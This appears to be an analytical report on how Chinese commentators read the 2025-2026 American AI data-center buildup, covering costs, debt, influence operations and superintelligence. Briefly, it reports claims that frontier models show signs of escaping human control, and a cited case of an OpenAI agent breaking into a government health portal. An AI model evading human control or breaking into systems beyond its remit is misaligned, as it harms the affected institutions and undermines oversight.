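| Xiao | "Wartime speed", "Build, baby, build!" | Permits, tariffs, companies' investment pledges | Technological leadership and more factories at home |
| Xin and colleagues | Apollo and Manhattan Project comparison | The Genesis order | A lead in scientific research |
| Lu and Cai Yue | Speeches by Vice President JD Vance, the Republican platform | Export controls, energy policy, defense spending | A gap that China cannot close |
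| Cai and Wang Yibo | "America First" and similar slogans | Data centers, chip subsidies, Genesis, AI exports | National power, Trump's own power and hegemony |
| Cai's interview | The Action Plan on exporting American AI | Trump's early limits on particular Chinese companies, Biden's chip controls | Dominance of the world's AI ecosystem |

Slogans are easy to adopt, and politicians choose them for an audience. "Dominance" in the Action Plan may express a real ambition, but it also helps win support for faster permits from Congress and from voters who dislike data centers. Cai herself observes that talk of competition with China still mobilizes Americans. Instructions to agencies deserve more weight than slogans. The Genesis order mentions dominance in its opening, but its instructions are to list, review, connect and demonstrate.

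Spending and construction are more reliable signs that a government or company means what it says, because both are expensive, but they are weaker evidence of its purpose. Xiao and Cai looked at many of the same data centers and subsidies, and one saw a manufacturing revival while the other saw a pursuit of power.

How the government uses the compute would be a better sign of its intentions. A state that hoped to win a permanent lead with one decisive AI system would probably concentrate its chips and best researchers on a single project and keep the results secret. The Genesis order divides the effort among at least 20 challenges and many laboratories, and allows companies and universities to take part. The order is therefore weak evidence of such a project, though it doesn't rule one out, since it requires security checks and could support secret work.

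Restrictions are the best evidence of American intentions toward China, since refusing to sell a chip to Chinese buyers has no obvious purpose other than to deny them its capabilities. Lu and Cai Yue's argument therefore rests mostly on the export controls. The controls show that American officials wanted to slow China down, but not that they wanted to make the gap permanent, and the resumption of chip sales in July 2025 is evidence against that stronger claim.

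## Chinese commentary on the American data-center buildup in 2026

In 2025 Chinese writers wondered whether Stargate's partners could find $500 billion in four years. In 2026 five American technology companies were on course to spend more than that in one year. Chinese commentators, most of them writing for newspapers and news agencies, now asked whether the United States had enough electricity, public support and credit to keep building at this pace.

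### "US data, computing in China"

Six days after the American midterm elections, the Global Times editorial *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026) discussed a joke that was spreading on the Chinese internet. The joke is that American companies will have to build their data centers in China because they can't build enough at home. A Sina Finance post on the editorial gives the Chinese phrase as 美数中算, which changes two characters of 东数西算, the name of the state program "East Data, West Compute".

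The editorial begins with American difficulties. Demand for computing power is growing quickly, but grid upgrades are far behind, and large data centers wait a long time for a connection. The newspaper expected more restrictions on data centers after the elections. It also called American construction slow and expensive, and said the gap between supply and demand was widening. China has cheaper energy, steadier power and the factories that make the equipment, and its government can plan data centers and power lines together. The two countries could therefore combine American research and software with Chinese construction and engineers.

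The newspaper had good reason to expect more restrictions. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that candidates in both parties were running advertisements against data centers, and that defeats for politicians who supported the centers could lead to more moratoriums. An earlier editorial in the paper's Chinese edition, summarized in Chinascope's *U.S. AI Data Centers Depend on China's Power Equipment*, cited a Bloomberg report that nearly half of the AI data centers planned in the United States for the year might be delayed or canceled for lack of electrical components.

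The offer of cooperation has wide exceptions. The Global Times calls for strict protection of data about national security, personal privacy and critical infrastructure, and it also mentions problems with slow connections, intellectual property and compliance. A company can train a model far from its customers, because no one is waiting for an answer during training, but it would have to keep some of its most valuable software in a country that the U.S. government treats as its main rival.

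The newspaper concedes that the idea is "far from reality" and that Chinese internet users mainly use it to mock American attempts to cut technological ties. It accuses Washington of abusing the concept of security and of having "weaponized" computing power, chips and data. It also invokes Trump's slogan, suggesting that cooperation with China could help make America great again if that includes lower living costs and better jobs.

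The editorial almost meets the test for the containment reading. It mentions export controls and investment reviews, but it attributes them to a "Cold War mentality" and never quite says that they are meant to make China fall behind. It treats the data centers as an ordinary response to customer demand. It also jokes about helping to build them, so its editor probably did not fear that they would give America an unassailable lead. However, machines on Chinese soil would at least be within Beijing's reach.

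### Checking the times and costs

The Global Times says American data center projects generally take more than three years, while a comparable 100-megawatt project in China takes about 12 months. It puts construction costs at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt in the United States and $5.5 million to $6.5 million in China. It attributes these figures to "some estimates" and names no source.

According to Paoli (2025), Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave a similar American figure in November 2025, saying it took about three years to go from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, using satellite images and permits, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Caixin's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months for the United States and 6 to 12 for China, a much smaller difference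 than the editorial's.

The estimates probably differ because some include the wait for electricity. Grid connections take an average of four years or more in many parts of North America, according to the property firm JLL, cited in GlobeSt's *North American Data Center Vacancy to Remain Zero for Several Years* (2026). A developer who waits for the grid can easily need more than three years, but generating power on site may take much less time.

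The Chinese figure of 12 months is realistic for a project that goes well. Epoch AI found that the first five buildings at one large campus owned by the Chinese company VNET each took roughly a year to go from cleared land to operation. The next four are on course to take about two years each.

Independent figures also support the claim that China builds more cheaply. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the British construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, gives 2025 costs of $9.5 million per megawatt in Charlotte, North Carolina, and $13.3 million in Silicon Valley. These figures are for ordinary air-cooled buildings, and the liquid-cooled ones that suit AI cost 7% to 10% more. *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025) puts the same firm's figure for Shanghai at $6.12 million. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield gives a range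 of $5.6 million to $8.6 million for mainland China in 2026, with $7.1 million for a mid-level specification, according to TechNode Global. The editorial's figures are therefore slightly low for both countries, but the difference between them is about right.

| | Global Times editorial | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build, United States | More than 3 years | About 3 years (Paoli); under 2 years for the largest sites (Epoch AI); 12–24 months (Caixin) |
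| Time to build, China | About 12 months for 100 megawatts | 6–12 months (Caixin); 1–2 years per building at one campus (Epoch AI) |
| Cost per megawatt, United States | $8–12 million | $9.5–13.3 million (Turner & Townsend) |
| Cost per megawatt, China | $5.5–6.5 million | $6.1 million in Shanghai (Ngo); $5.6–8.6 million (TechNode Global) |

These costs leave out the chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data center. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimates that a 100-megawatt campus for training AI cost about $4.1 billion in 2025, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* (roughly, "The biggest investment wave in history: AI infrastructure averages 3.6% of American GDP a year"). About two-thirds of that went on computing equipment. Based on the middle of each range in the editorial, building the same campus in China would save $4 million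 per megawatt, or $400 million, which is about 10% of the total.

The company could lose more than it saved, because American export controls would stop it from bringing its best chips. Epoch AI projects that the VNET campus will have the computing power of 388,000 Nvidia H100 chips by September 2027, at a cost of $26.5 billion, or about $68,000 per H100 equivalent. The figure for Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, is about $31,000. These are estimates for only two sites, but they suggest that computing power is not yet cheaper in China, even though buildings are.

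Electricity is a stronger argument for China. The editorial gives no prices, but Caixin reports that a one-gigawatt data center uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a price one cent lower per kilowatt-hour would save $88 million annually. The Chinese grid also has more room for data centers. Caixin reports that they could use 5.3% of China's electricity by 2030, while Xinhua cites a forecast of up to 11.8% for the United States.

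### Warnings about American debt

Other Chinese commentators asked whether American companies could pay for what they were building. Early in 2026 Qiao Xiao wrote in the Global Times' Chinese edition that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would spend nearly $700 billion that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The article was titled *无护栏的AI"狂欢"威胁美国经济* (roughly, "An AI 'revelry' without guardrails threatens the American economy"). Qiao was especially worried about circular investment, in which large technology companies invest in AI laboratories that then spend the money on the investors' chips and cloud services. Qiao compared this to the last days of the internet bubble in 2000, when suppliers lent customers the money to buy their products.

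If a chipmaker invests $2 billion in a cloud company and the cloud company spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker can report $2 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid. The arrangement works if customers arrive later, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses its investment and a buyer.

*美国AI投资热潮下的"内贷危机"* (Yicai, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. The title means roughly "The 'internal lending crisis' beneath America's AI investment boom" and plays on 次贷危机, the Chinese name for the subprime mortgage crisis. Yicai, a Shanghai financial news outlet, cites research by the Bank for International Settlements that found 55.2% of the investment American AI companies received between 2021 and 2025 came from other companies in the same supply chain. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that American AI data centers would need $8.5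 trillion in revenue by 2030 to earn a 12% return, but could expect less than $3.6 trillion.

Yicai attributes the scale of the spending to competition between companies. Each fears losing its position if it invests too little, so they build before they know how much demand there will be. The industry as a whole therefore builds too much, even though each decision may be sensible for the company making it. On this account, the buildup did not require planning by Washington.

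Caixin's *How the U.S. AI Boom Echoes the Financial Crisis* (2026) describes American companies borrowing unprecedented amounts as cheap Chinese alternatives close the technological gap. In 2025, Chinese writers had argued that DeepSeek's success showed enormous spending was unnecessary. The Caixin commentary suggests that such success can also push American companies to spend more.

The 21st Century Business Herald article *重视美国AI投资热潮背后的风险* (2026; roughly, "Take the risks behind America's AI investment boom seriously") considers American technology shares reasonably valued and doubts that they are in a bubble. Its concern is that companies are using long-term debt to buy equipment that soon goes out of date. For example, if a company borrowed $10 billion for ten years to buy chips that earned good money for only five, it would spend the second half of the loan paying for chips that brought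 in little, while also having to find money for new ones.

The Herald sees this as a danger well beyond the United States. Technology companies now compete with the American government for long-term loans, which pushes up the interest Washington pays. Investors around the world use the interest rate on American government debt as a benchmark, so borrowing becomes more expensive elsewhere too. The Herald says the boom is "exporting" (导出) financial fragility to government bonds, private lending and the world's dollar funding. A week earlier, Xinhua had similarly warned that foreign companies and emerging economies that borrow in dollars could find it harder to refinance their debts.

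In both articles, the scale of American spending endangers other countries because it could lead to a financial crash. Neither article singles out China, but China lends a great deal to the American government and sells goods to many countries that borrow in dollars, so a crash would probably hurt it too. The articles don't discuss what the United States might do to China with data centers that worked as planned.

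The Herald reports that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, also discussed the boom at a conference in October. He said it was now one of the main forces driving up share prices worldwide, and that markets had become closely linked and volatile. Pan outranks everyone else who commented, but he was summarizing the views of international organizations and other central banks.

The Herald ends by criticizing an American model of "putting in more capital to achieve monopoly" (投入更多资本实现垄断). It is describing companies that want to dominate a market, and it complains that they may be unable to afford it. Out of context, the phrase could be mistaken for the breakout reading, since a monopoly can be a very durable lead.

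The warnings became more urgent in late November, after the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 10.4% in a week. Xinhua reported that five large companies had invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. It also argued that the public was bearing part of the cost, citing Massachusetts Institute of Technology research that found a new data center raised average local electricity prices by 2.7%.

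Most of the evidence in these articles comes from Western sources, including the European Central Bank, the credit rating agency S&P and a Federal Reserve governor. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in repeating bad news about American companies, but many American and European officials share the worry.

The same articles also contain some contrary evidence. Yicai reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a sign of substantial demand. The company's operating loss was about 3% of that revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh, whom 许 cites at length, has not concluded that AI is a bubble and thinks it is too early to speak of a risk to the whole financial system.

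He is more concerned about debt that investors can't easily see. At Meta's Hyperion data center, a separate company owes $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, and the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. If the assets lost 10% of their value, the owners' share would be gone, and the lenders would bear any further loss. The buildings would still remain, and a richer company could buy them cheaply, so a crash might slow the American buildup for some years without undoing it.

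### China's own plan

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Beijing intended to spend around ¥2 trillion over five years on its own national network of data centers. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was drafting the plan with other agencies. Under the plan, state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and connect them by 2028. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips.

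Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The total could reach ¥5 trillion if work on the power grid is included. The discussions were at an early stage, and the planning agency did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment.

*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the policy consultancy Trivium China, pointed out that officials had forecast the same ¥2 trillion in January 2025, when three agencies issued guidelines for data infrastructure. Stargate's founders announced their project that month, but such guidelines usually take many months to prepare, so Beijing is unlikely to have chosen the sum in response to Stargate.

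The plan is also small by American standards. It comes to about $60 billion a year, while Trivium China expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $760 billion in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and a dollar buys more construction in China. At the editorial's costs, $60 billion would pay for as many buildings in China as $100 billion would in the United States, which is still less than a seventh of the $760 billion.

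Bloomberg wrote that the plan would fuel Beijing's ambition to surpass the United States in AI, but did not attribute this to an official. The reasons stated in Chinese plans are more domestic. East Data, West Compute, which moves computing work to China's cheaper west, dates from February 2022, according to the Estonian defense think tank ICDS (2025). It therefore predates both the CHIPS Act and Stargate.

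China's latest five-year plan adds a concern about waste, which would be a problem for Beijing regardless of the American buildup. *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, published by DigiChina, a forum at Stanford University, reports that local governments had rushed to build data centers to meet official targets, often without checking whether the local grid could support them. The national network is supposed to send work to data centers with spare capacity, and the plan tells local officials to stop wasting money on poorly planned projects.

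The state press presents the program to foreigners in similar terms. In November an article in the overseas edition of the People's Daily collected praise from foreign media for Chinese data centers that use desert wind or seawater cooling, and for Chinese computing services in Africa and Southeast Asia. It described computing power as a tool for development that countries can share. It also reported that by the end of March China had two and a half times as much AI computing capacity as a year earlier, but did not compare this with an American figure.

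The requirement for Chinese technology is harder to explain without reference to the United States. A government that only wanted cheap computing for its hospitals and factories would let them buy the best chips available. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about a generation behind its best, but deliveries had not begun by June. Bloomberg took this as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips. The 80% rule would protect the network if Washington changed its policy again. The program as a whole looks like domestic development, but its purchasing rule is at least partly a response to American export controls.

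### The accounts that OpenAI banned

On social media, some Chinese accounts posed as Americans to criticize data centers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that were probably based in China. The users had asked ChatGPT for short English comments and images arguing that data centers were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the material, sometimes with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI named the operation "Data Center Bandwagon".

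OpenAI is fairly confident that the operation came from China but less confident about who was responsible. The users wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters of mainland China, hid their location, and asked for help with work reports about building credible accounts and avoiding detection. They also tried to generate insults against Chinese dissidents. OpenAI concluded from this that they "likely" belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. It did not name the company or any province, or trace the work to the central government.

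A second group of accounts produced comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy, accusing the United States of seeking technological dominance and the power to make the rules. Their vocabulary suggested a link to China's police, but OpenAI could not determine which institution they worked for.

Most of the operations' posts received little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that they had changed public opinion. OpenAI needs many data centers, so it has a commercial interest in portraying opposition to them as foreign. That makes its admission that the campaign failed more credible than its warnings about what the campaign means.

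In August, X also said that it had identified 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations and that about 200 of them had posted on American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Those accounts are 0.1% of the total and far too few to explain a national protest movement, so the headline is misleading.

The small number of accounts, the provincial clients and the mixture of targets fit a propaganda contractor's routine work better than an urgent effort to stop a dangerous project. A contractor has everyday reasons to pick a subject that already divides Americans. If Beijing had ordered the posts to slow American AI, they would be a very mild example of the covert interference that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from a government that fears a rival's breakout.

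China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but firmly opposed "any groundless attacks or smears against China", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*. The embassy did not address the specific accounts.

Hu Dingkun gave a fuller reply in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper run by the Chinese science ministry. The English version of the article is *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026). Hu was also answering Tom Cotton, an American senator who had asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign manipulation of the debate. Hu wrote that such accusations had no real evidence behind them and cited an analyst at Graphika, an American company that studies social media. She had found no organized or large-scale foreign campaign and said that Americans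 were leading the opposition.

Hu is right that the opposition is American. He cites a Gallup survey in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and a report that protests had canceled or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. But he overstates his case when he says there was no evidence, because OpenAI had published screenshots and described how the accounts worked. Graphika's finding is consistent with a small campaign that almost nobody noticed.

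Hu blames electricity prices for the opposition, as the banned accounts did. He says prices in areas with many data centers rose 267% in five years, far higher than the 2.7% Xinhua cited in November. Hu's figure is probably for wholesale power in the worst-affected places, and it includes every cause of the increase. Xinhua's is an estimate of how much data centers themselves add to local retail prices, so it is a better guide to what they cost a household.

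## Chinese texts on superintelligence and American compute

Chinese commentary on American data centers has mostly been about money, electricity and market share. Chinese texts on AGI and superintelligence are another place to look for the view that Washington wants to use advanced AI to gain a permanent lead. The most prominent recent one is an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that warns of an intelligence explosion.

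### The *Qiushi* essay

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still, so that their abilities grow very quickly. People fear it for two reasons. The first, and the only one that concerns an American breakout, is that one country's AI might start improving itself a few months before anyone else's, and the lead could then grow until nobody could close it. The second is that people might lose control of systems that change faster than anyone can test them.

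Qing Yuan (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing adds that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

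The essay is signed Qing Yuan, possibly a pen name, and lists no title or institution. *Qiushi* printed it in a November 2026 issue, which gives the warning more weight than it would have in an academic journal, but less than a leader's speech. Qing quotes Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the quoted lines, Xi mentions opportunities, governance challenges and the need to keep AI safe, but not an intelligence explosion, so the strongest language is Qing's own.

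The warning is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a list of dangers that includes forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that leave commanders less time to decide. Qing doesn't blame any country for these dangers.

Qing names the United States only once, saying that it and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries try to balance those rights with the public interest. Later, Qing accuses "individual countries" (个别国家), a phrase that Chinese writers often use for the United States, of imposing round after round of export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. Qing complains that this widens the gap between rich and poor countries and destroys the trust that governments need to cooperate on military AI. Qing never claims that the controls are meant to make China fall behind, so the essay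 does not go as far as the containment reading.

Qing mentions compute only as something that poor countries lack. Qing cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and wants richer countries to help the others with computing power and training. The essay treats the intelligence explosion as a danger to everyone and doesn't mention American data centers or a race for a decisive advantage.

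*Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version of the essay on 27 November as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). This version reproduces only the first of the essay's three main parts, which includes the passage on the intelligence explosion but not the complaint about export controls.

Qing's proposals are mild for someone who thinks human survival could be at stake. Qing says that AI should always remain under human control and that governments should oppose putting one country's security above another's. In Qing's view, they should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because rival blocs can't agree on much more for now.

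### Lu Chuanying on the American road to AGI

Lu Chuanying's *中美通向AGI的不同道路比较* (roughly, "A comparison of the Chinese and American roads to AGI") is calmer and comes closer to the breakout reading. It appeared in a collection on AI in China and the United States that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published in June 2026. Lu and Cai Yue had written in 2025 about Washington's wish to lock in its lead. In the 2026 article, Lu explains what he thinks the Americans are building.

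In Lu's view, the United States follows a "model-centered road" with AGI as the ultimate goal. Stargate supplies computing power that can keep growing for the next generation of general models. The AI Action Plan and related orders of July 2025 are meant to produce breakthroughs and, together with export controls, to maintain a generational gap in technology (技术代差). The Genesis Mission then applies the best models to energy, materials and the life sciences. Washington hopes its lead will also let it set the world's standards in practice.

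In this account, the goal is a large lead, gained through advanced AI. But a rival can close a generational gap. China's best models could, for example, stay a year behind America's for a long time without falling further back, and the Americans could lose that lead by betting on the wrong technology. Lu thinks this is a real possibility, because the American approach concentrates money and chips on one technical route and would be hard to change if that route stopped working.

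Lu has described both parts of a breakout, AGI and a permanent lead, but in separate articles and without combining them. In 2025, he and Cai Yue described a gap that China could never close, created mainly through export controls. In his 2026 article, he discusses AGI but doesn't claim that the lead would be permanent.

Lu also describes the American strategy without much hostility. He says China follows a "general infrastructure road", spreading AI through the economy with computing networks, shared data and practical uses, and its strategy documents do not explicitly name AGI as a goal. This approach is more stable but harder to coordinate, and breakthroughs may come more slowly. Lu calls both roads rational choices for countries with different institutions. Although a rational policy can still be dangerous to a rival, he gives no sign of thinking that China must stop the American one.

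Lu distinguishes the roles of government and companies more carefully than Li and Yang do. He says the American government plans, funds basic research and supervises safety, while a few large companies build the models. However, he wrongly treats Stargate as the centerpiece of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. Biden signed that order a week before the private partners launched Stargate.

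Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces, which might tempt it to try. The weaker side might then feel that it had to use its weapons before it lost them. An ability to disarm a nuclear rival would be close to a decisive advantage, but Qi doesn't link it to American data centers or present it as Washington's aim. He describes it as a danger that both governments should manage, and suggests promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

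Zhou Li (2026) writes that the American government is promoting the $500 billion Stargate project to consolidate the country's competitive advantage, an ordinary aim for a country with a large AI industry. The claim appears in *从技术变革到全球治理* (roughly, "From technological change to global governance"), an article for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club. Zhou also thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is still narrowing and that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on computing power, so on this view the buildup hasn't given the United States a secure lead.

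### Three American prompts

Three American documents gave Chinese officials and scholars an occasion to discuss a breakout directly, but few seem to have done so. Governments leave many foreign proposals unanswered, so we can't infer from this whether Beijing believes in a breakout.

The first was the AGI program that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended in November 2024, a Manhattan Project-like effort "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The commission reasoned in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024) that a country with a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and benefit far into the century. The commission had members from both parties, according to *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*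 (Martina and Tong, 2024).

A Chinese analyst who wanted to prove that Americans were seeking a breakout would find few better quotations than this one, though it comes from an advisory body. No direct Chinese reply to the proposal has been found. A spokesperson may have answered a question about it that week, and Li and Yang's paper on Stargate may include details from the proposal without naming it.

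The second prompt was the proposal of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). It too seems to have drawn no Chinese reply that mentions it by name, although observers abroad could easily have missed a discussion in a specialist journal or a closed meeting. Two Chinese articles are relevant to its reasoning.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticize comparing AI to nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They think the comparison leads people to stress that both technologies are disruptive while ignoring how differently they work, and to treat China and the United States like the two Cold War superpowers while forgetting everyone else.

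The second mistake matters for any plan based on deterrence. If a company or a third country can build a dangerous system, or sabotage someone else's, an understanding between Beijing and Washington won't be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that their threat of sabotage applies to any state seeking dominance, and that they borrow the logic of nuclear deterrence without claiming AI resembles a bomb.

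Cai Cuihong, the Fudan professor who has written about American technology policy as war, explains another difference in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* (2025; roughly, "Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"). Nobody can count an AI model's abilities the way satellites and treaty inspectors could count missiles and warheads during the Cold War, so each government may overestimate the other's AI capabilities and overreact. AI Frontiers raised a similar objection to MAIM.

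Cai also explains why a state might attack first. AI-assisted cyberattacks could disable command networks before a war began, so a government might worry that waiting would leave it unable to respond. This is a fear of an attack that uses AI, whereas MAIM concerns the fear of what a rival will be able to do once it has superintelligence. Cai cites a 2022 article by Schmidt but not the MAIM proposal.

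The third prompt, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, is less relevant than its name suggests, because it is a voluntary safety agreement between Trump and six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI business. CCTV News (2026) reported in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (roughly, "Several American technology companies sign a voluntary AI safety agreement") that the companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, outside reviewers and supervision by an independent board committee. They will watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and try to stop models from breaking into other systems.

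On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage, the term therefore no longer means only AI far more capable than people. A Chinese article from after September 2026 that discusses American "superintelligence" (超级智能) may be about AI in general.

Chinese state media reported the accord with little criticism. Xinhua's first report was two paragraphs long and offered no opinion. CCTV News mentioned American press reports that the promises were not legally binding and carried no penalties. CCTV's *World Weekly* (2026), in an episode titled *中美AI "拐点"?* (roughly, "A turning point for AI in China and the United States?"), discussed the accord in the context of Americans' fear of losing control of AI. Its examples included an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal and a military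 AI system that mistook a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material.

*World Weekly* also quoted the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wants an "AI-first" military that will become increasingly dominant. The program warned of the unknown risks of rushing into military AI. It used the language of an arms race, and the danger it described was an accident or a misjudgment.

No Chinese official appears to have commented on the accord. The foreign ministry had commented on the term three days earlier, after Xi's state visit to Washington, because the American summary of the visit used it. A spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of words and that the two sides could keep discussing the subject as AI develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This polite answer about vocabulary reveals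 little about what the ministry thinks of superintelligence.

The timing made criticism unlikely. At the summit, the two presidents had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they had also agreed on what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. Trump was less cooperative when he announced the accord, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

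### What officials mean by "AI hegemony"

On 27 July 2026, MOFCOM used a version of the phrase "AI hegemony" to complain about statements by senior American officials, a narrower complaint than the phrase suggests. The officials had said they would investigate Chinese AI companies for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. They had also threatened sanctions for the theft of intellectual property.

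MOFCOM replied that these accusations and threats had no factual or legal basis, applied double standards, and were "a typical form of AI hegemonism". Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) translates the phrase as "typical acts of AI hegemony", which makes it clearer that the ministry was describing conduct. The statement doesn't mention data centers, chips or AGI. The ministry was objecting to threats against Chinese companies, and its complaint would not have applied to an increase in American computing power alone.

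MOFCOM's main evidence was that Chinese models had come out very soon after the American models they supposedly copied, and that some were already better at certain tasks. The argument about dates has some force, because a company that releases a model two weeks after an American one is unlikely to have trained it mainly on the new model's answers, but it could have used an older American model. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any. That supports the charge of double standards, but it doesn't show that the Chinese companies are innocent.

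The statement fits the containment reading, since MOFCOM accused Washington of threatening to "suppress" Chinese companies with sanctions. It doesn't fit the breakout reading, because the ministry claimed that Chinese models were ahead in some areas and so presented the United States as punishing competitors for catching up.

MOFCOM threatened "all necessary measures" if American action substantively harmed China's interests. It also asked for more dialogue on AI and noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The phrase "AI hegemony" comes from a dispute over sanctions, and citing it as evidence of Chinese alarm about Stargate would take it out of context.

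### Cai Cuihong on the Thucydides trap

Those start-ups are a good example of Cai's argument about the Thucydides trap. This is the idea, popularized by the American political scientist Graham Allison, that war becomes likely when a rising power frightens an established one. Cai thinks AI makes the trap more dangerous in some ways but also gives China and the United States new reasons to avoid it.

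As Cai states it, the case for alarm is that AI can improve armies, industry and government at the same time, and a country with more computing power, more data and better models can use them to get further ahead. Power could therefore shift in years instead of decades. Cai cites a Federal Reserve report that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%. She says that China fears the United States will use export controls, alliances and a technology blockade to confine it permanently to a restricted niche.

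This is the most direct description of a fear of permanent disadvantage in any of these texts, though the fear is still mainly of exclusion. Cai discusses self-reinforcing AI advantages in a different part of the article and doesn't say that Washington plans to use them to make its lead permanent. She also thinks anxiety partly distorts and exaggerates both countries' fears. Americans worry that China will overtake them within a few years.

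Cai then gives several reasons why the rivalry should stay within limits, the first of which is economic. American companies design the best AI chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and China refines rare earths, packages and tests chips, and buys a great many of them. A serious conflict would damage every part of this chain, and even an export control hurts the country that imposes it.

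The second is that both countries face dangers neither can protect itself from alone, such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids or a system that escapes human control. Cai notes that China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, when they trusted each other very little. She adds that safety work can reassure a rival. If one country makes its models easier to inspect and control, the other has less reason to panic, whereas a new missile defense system usually has the opposite effect. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is the kind of minimal cooperation she expected.

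Researchers are another restraint because they share code, tests and papers across borders, which gives each country a more realistic idea of what the other can do. Open models also make it harder for one government to monopolize a technology. Finally, Cai argues that power in AI is too scattered for anyone to control all of it, since different companies and countries lead in chips, models and popular applications. She calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争), in which two competitors depend on a system and would both be hurt by destroying it.

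There are good objections to this. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war. Governments can also restrict open models and scientific exchange, as the threatened sanctions of July 2026 showed. A shared danger doesn't always produce cooperation, because each country may want to control the dangerous technology itself. Cai admits that governments pursue safety and advantage at the same time, and that one side's precautions can look to the other like an attempt to get ahead.

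Cai's argument also deals more with war than with ambition. Economic ties might stop Washington from attacking China without stopping it from trying to build an AI that nobody could match. She would answer that such a lead is hard to secure when the technology depends on so many countries and spreads so easily. But both governments are trying to depend less on each other. The United States is paying companies to build chip factories at home, and Cai advises China to make its own chips and models, which would weaken the first restraint she describes.
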